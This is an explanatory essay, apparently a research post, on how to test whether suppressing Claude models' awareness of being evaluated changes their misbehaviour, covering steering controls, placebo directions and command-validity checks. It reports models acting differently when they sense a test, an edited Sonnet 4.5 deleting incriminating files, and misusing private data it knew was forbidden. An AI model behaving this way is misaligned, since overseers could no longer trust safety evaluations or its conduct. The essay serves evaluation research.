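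In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. Its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found that this awareness has only modest effects on behaviour.

### When suppression changes nothing

If misbehaviour stays at the same rate after suppression, awareness may not have been affecting it. But there are several other possible reasons.

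The sample may be too small to reliably detect an increase of 1 or 2 percentage points. At 95 per cent confidence, zero cases in 50 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent, and zero in 100 with up to about 3 per cent.

The edit may also have failed to remove the awareness. Counting how often a model mentions a test is much easier than measuring what it represents without saying so. Mowshowitz notes in his post on Opus 4.6 that suppression reduced the awareness the model expressed but seemed to have little effect on the awareness it didn't express. Hua would have more confidence in the Opus 4.5 results if mentions had fallen to zero, and suggests steering several layers instead of one. A commenter on Hua's post objects that a vector could bring mentions to zero by making the model less willing to say controversial things, while the awareness continued to influence its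 actions.

The edit may instead have removed both the awareness and the ability to misbehave. A model that can no longer follow a long scenario may not find the incriminating files. Hua noticed that some conditions for Opus 4.5 had fewer than 100 results and wondered whether the missing ones were incoherent. If they were, the remaining runs could be those in which the edit had the least effect.

A researcher can narrow down these explanations by applying the same method to a model in which it should have an effect, such as one trained to behave differently in tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 partly serves this purpose. Under nearly every vector, this version stopped mentioning a test entirely, and its misbehaviour rose more than the final version's did. Because the method can change behaviour in a closely related model, the smaller effect in the final version is more informative.

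### What could replace a rulebook

Safety tests often let the model use tools by issuing commands to read, send or delete something. Software can check whether each command follows the required format and whether the action is possible, for example whether the file exists. Every action then falls into one of four groups: possible and harmless, possible and harmful, impossible, or malformed. If steering shifts actions from the harmless group to the harmful one without increasing the other two, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

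The scenario can make this check much stricter. If a folder contains 20 files and two are incriminating, a model that deletes two at random would choose exactly those two once in 190 attempts on average. In Anthropic's example, the edited Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, which is some evidence that it still understood the situation. The system card does not report how often the edited model's commands were valid.

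A valid command doesn't show why the model chose it, just as a legal chess move doesn't show how strong the player is. If the software permits only valid commands, every command will be valid whatever the edit does, as with Leela's legal moves. Correct formatting can also survive substantial edits. Hsu and colleagues pushed the sentiment of two fields in a JSON record in opposite directions, and the record kept the right structure.

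The model also had to copy a third field in that record unchanged, and it did. Safety tests can include similar facts that the edit should not affect. After suppression, a model should still correctly identify who gave it instructions, what the files contain and which actions the rules forbid. In one of Anthropic's longer scenarios, the edited Sonnet 4.5 used private data it was not supposed to use and stated that this violated the policy, so it evidently still had access to the rule.

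It is hard to decide in advance what an edit should leave unchanged. If noticing a test is part of how a model recognises misuse, a change in its judgement of misuse would be a real effect of editing its test awareness, not collateral damage. Safety traits also strongly affect each other. *SteeringSafety* reports that steering against refusal often impaired moral judgement, by up to 26 per cent. Steering on hallucination moved political views to the right in some models and to the left in others.

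Another check is to reverse the edit, as in the experiment with stories. If subtracting an awareness vector increases misbehaviour, adding it should reduce misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5 is a poor model for this test because its misbehaviour rate without an edit is already zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 is more suitable because its rate is about 11 per cent and could fall. Even if the effect reverses fully, the test would not separate awareness from ethical behaviour if the vector combines the two, because reversing the edit would reverse both.

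Placebo directions can help with that problem, but they may not be neutral. According to another summary, hugobowne's *Section 4b*, steering Claude Mythos Preview towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and act more destructively, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. None of these emotions is about being tested. If calmness raises misbehaviour as much as suppressing awareness does, both edits may work by making the model think less before it acts. Several placebos, including some for caution and calmness, would be better than ten features chosen at random.

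The main experiments described here meet these standards only in part. A dash means that the experiment did not include the check:

| Claim | Control | Opposite effects | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plane controls refusal (Vu and Nguyen) | Random plane, probably a much smaller edit | Yes | Six benchmarks |
| Harmless features break refusal (Korznikov and colleagues) | Random vectors of equal length | – | One benchmark |
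| Suppressing awareness raises misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Random features, matched to 10 of 14 vectors | – | Garbled output excluded |

The claim about refusal has the best support because the effect reverses and most other abilities remain intact, but it still needs a random control of equal size. For Sonnet 4.5, the most useful additions would be placebos for caution and calmness and a count of valid commands, both of which could use the same scenarios.
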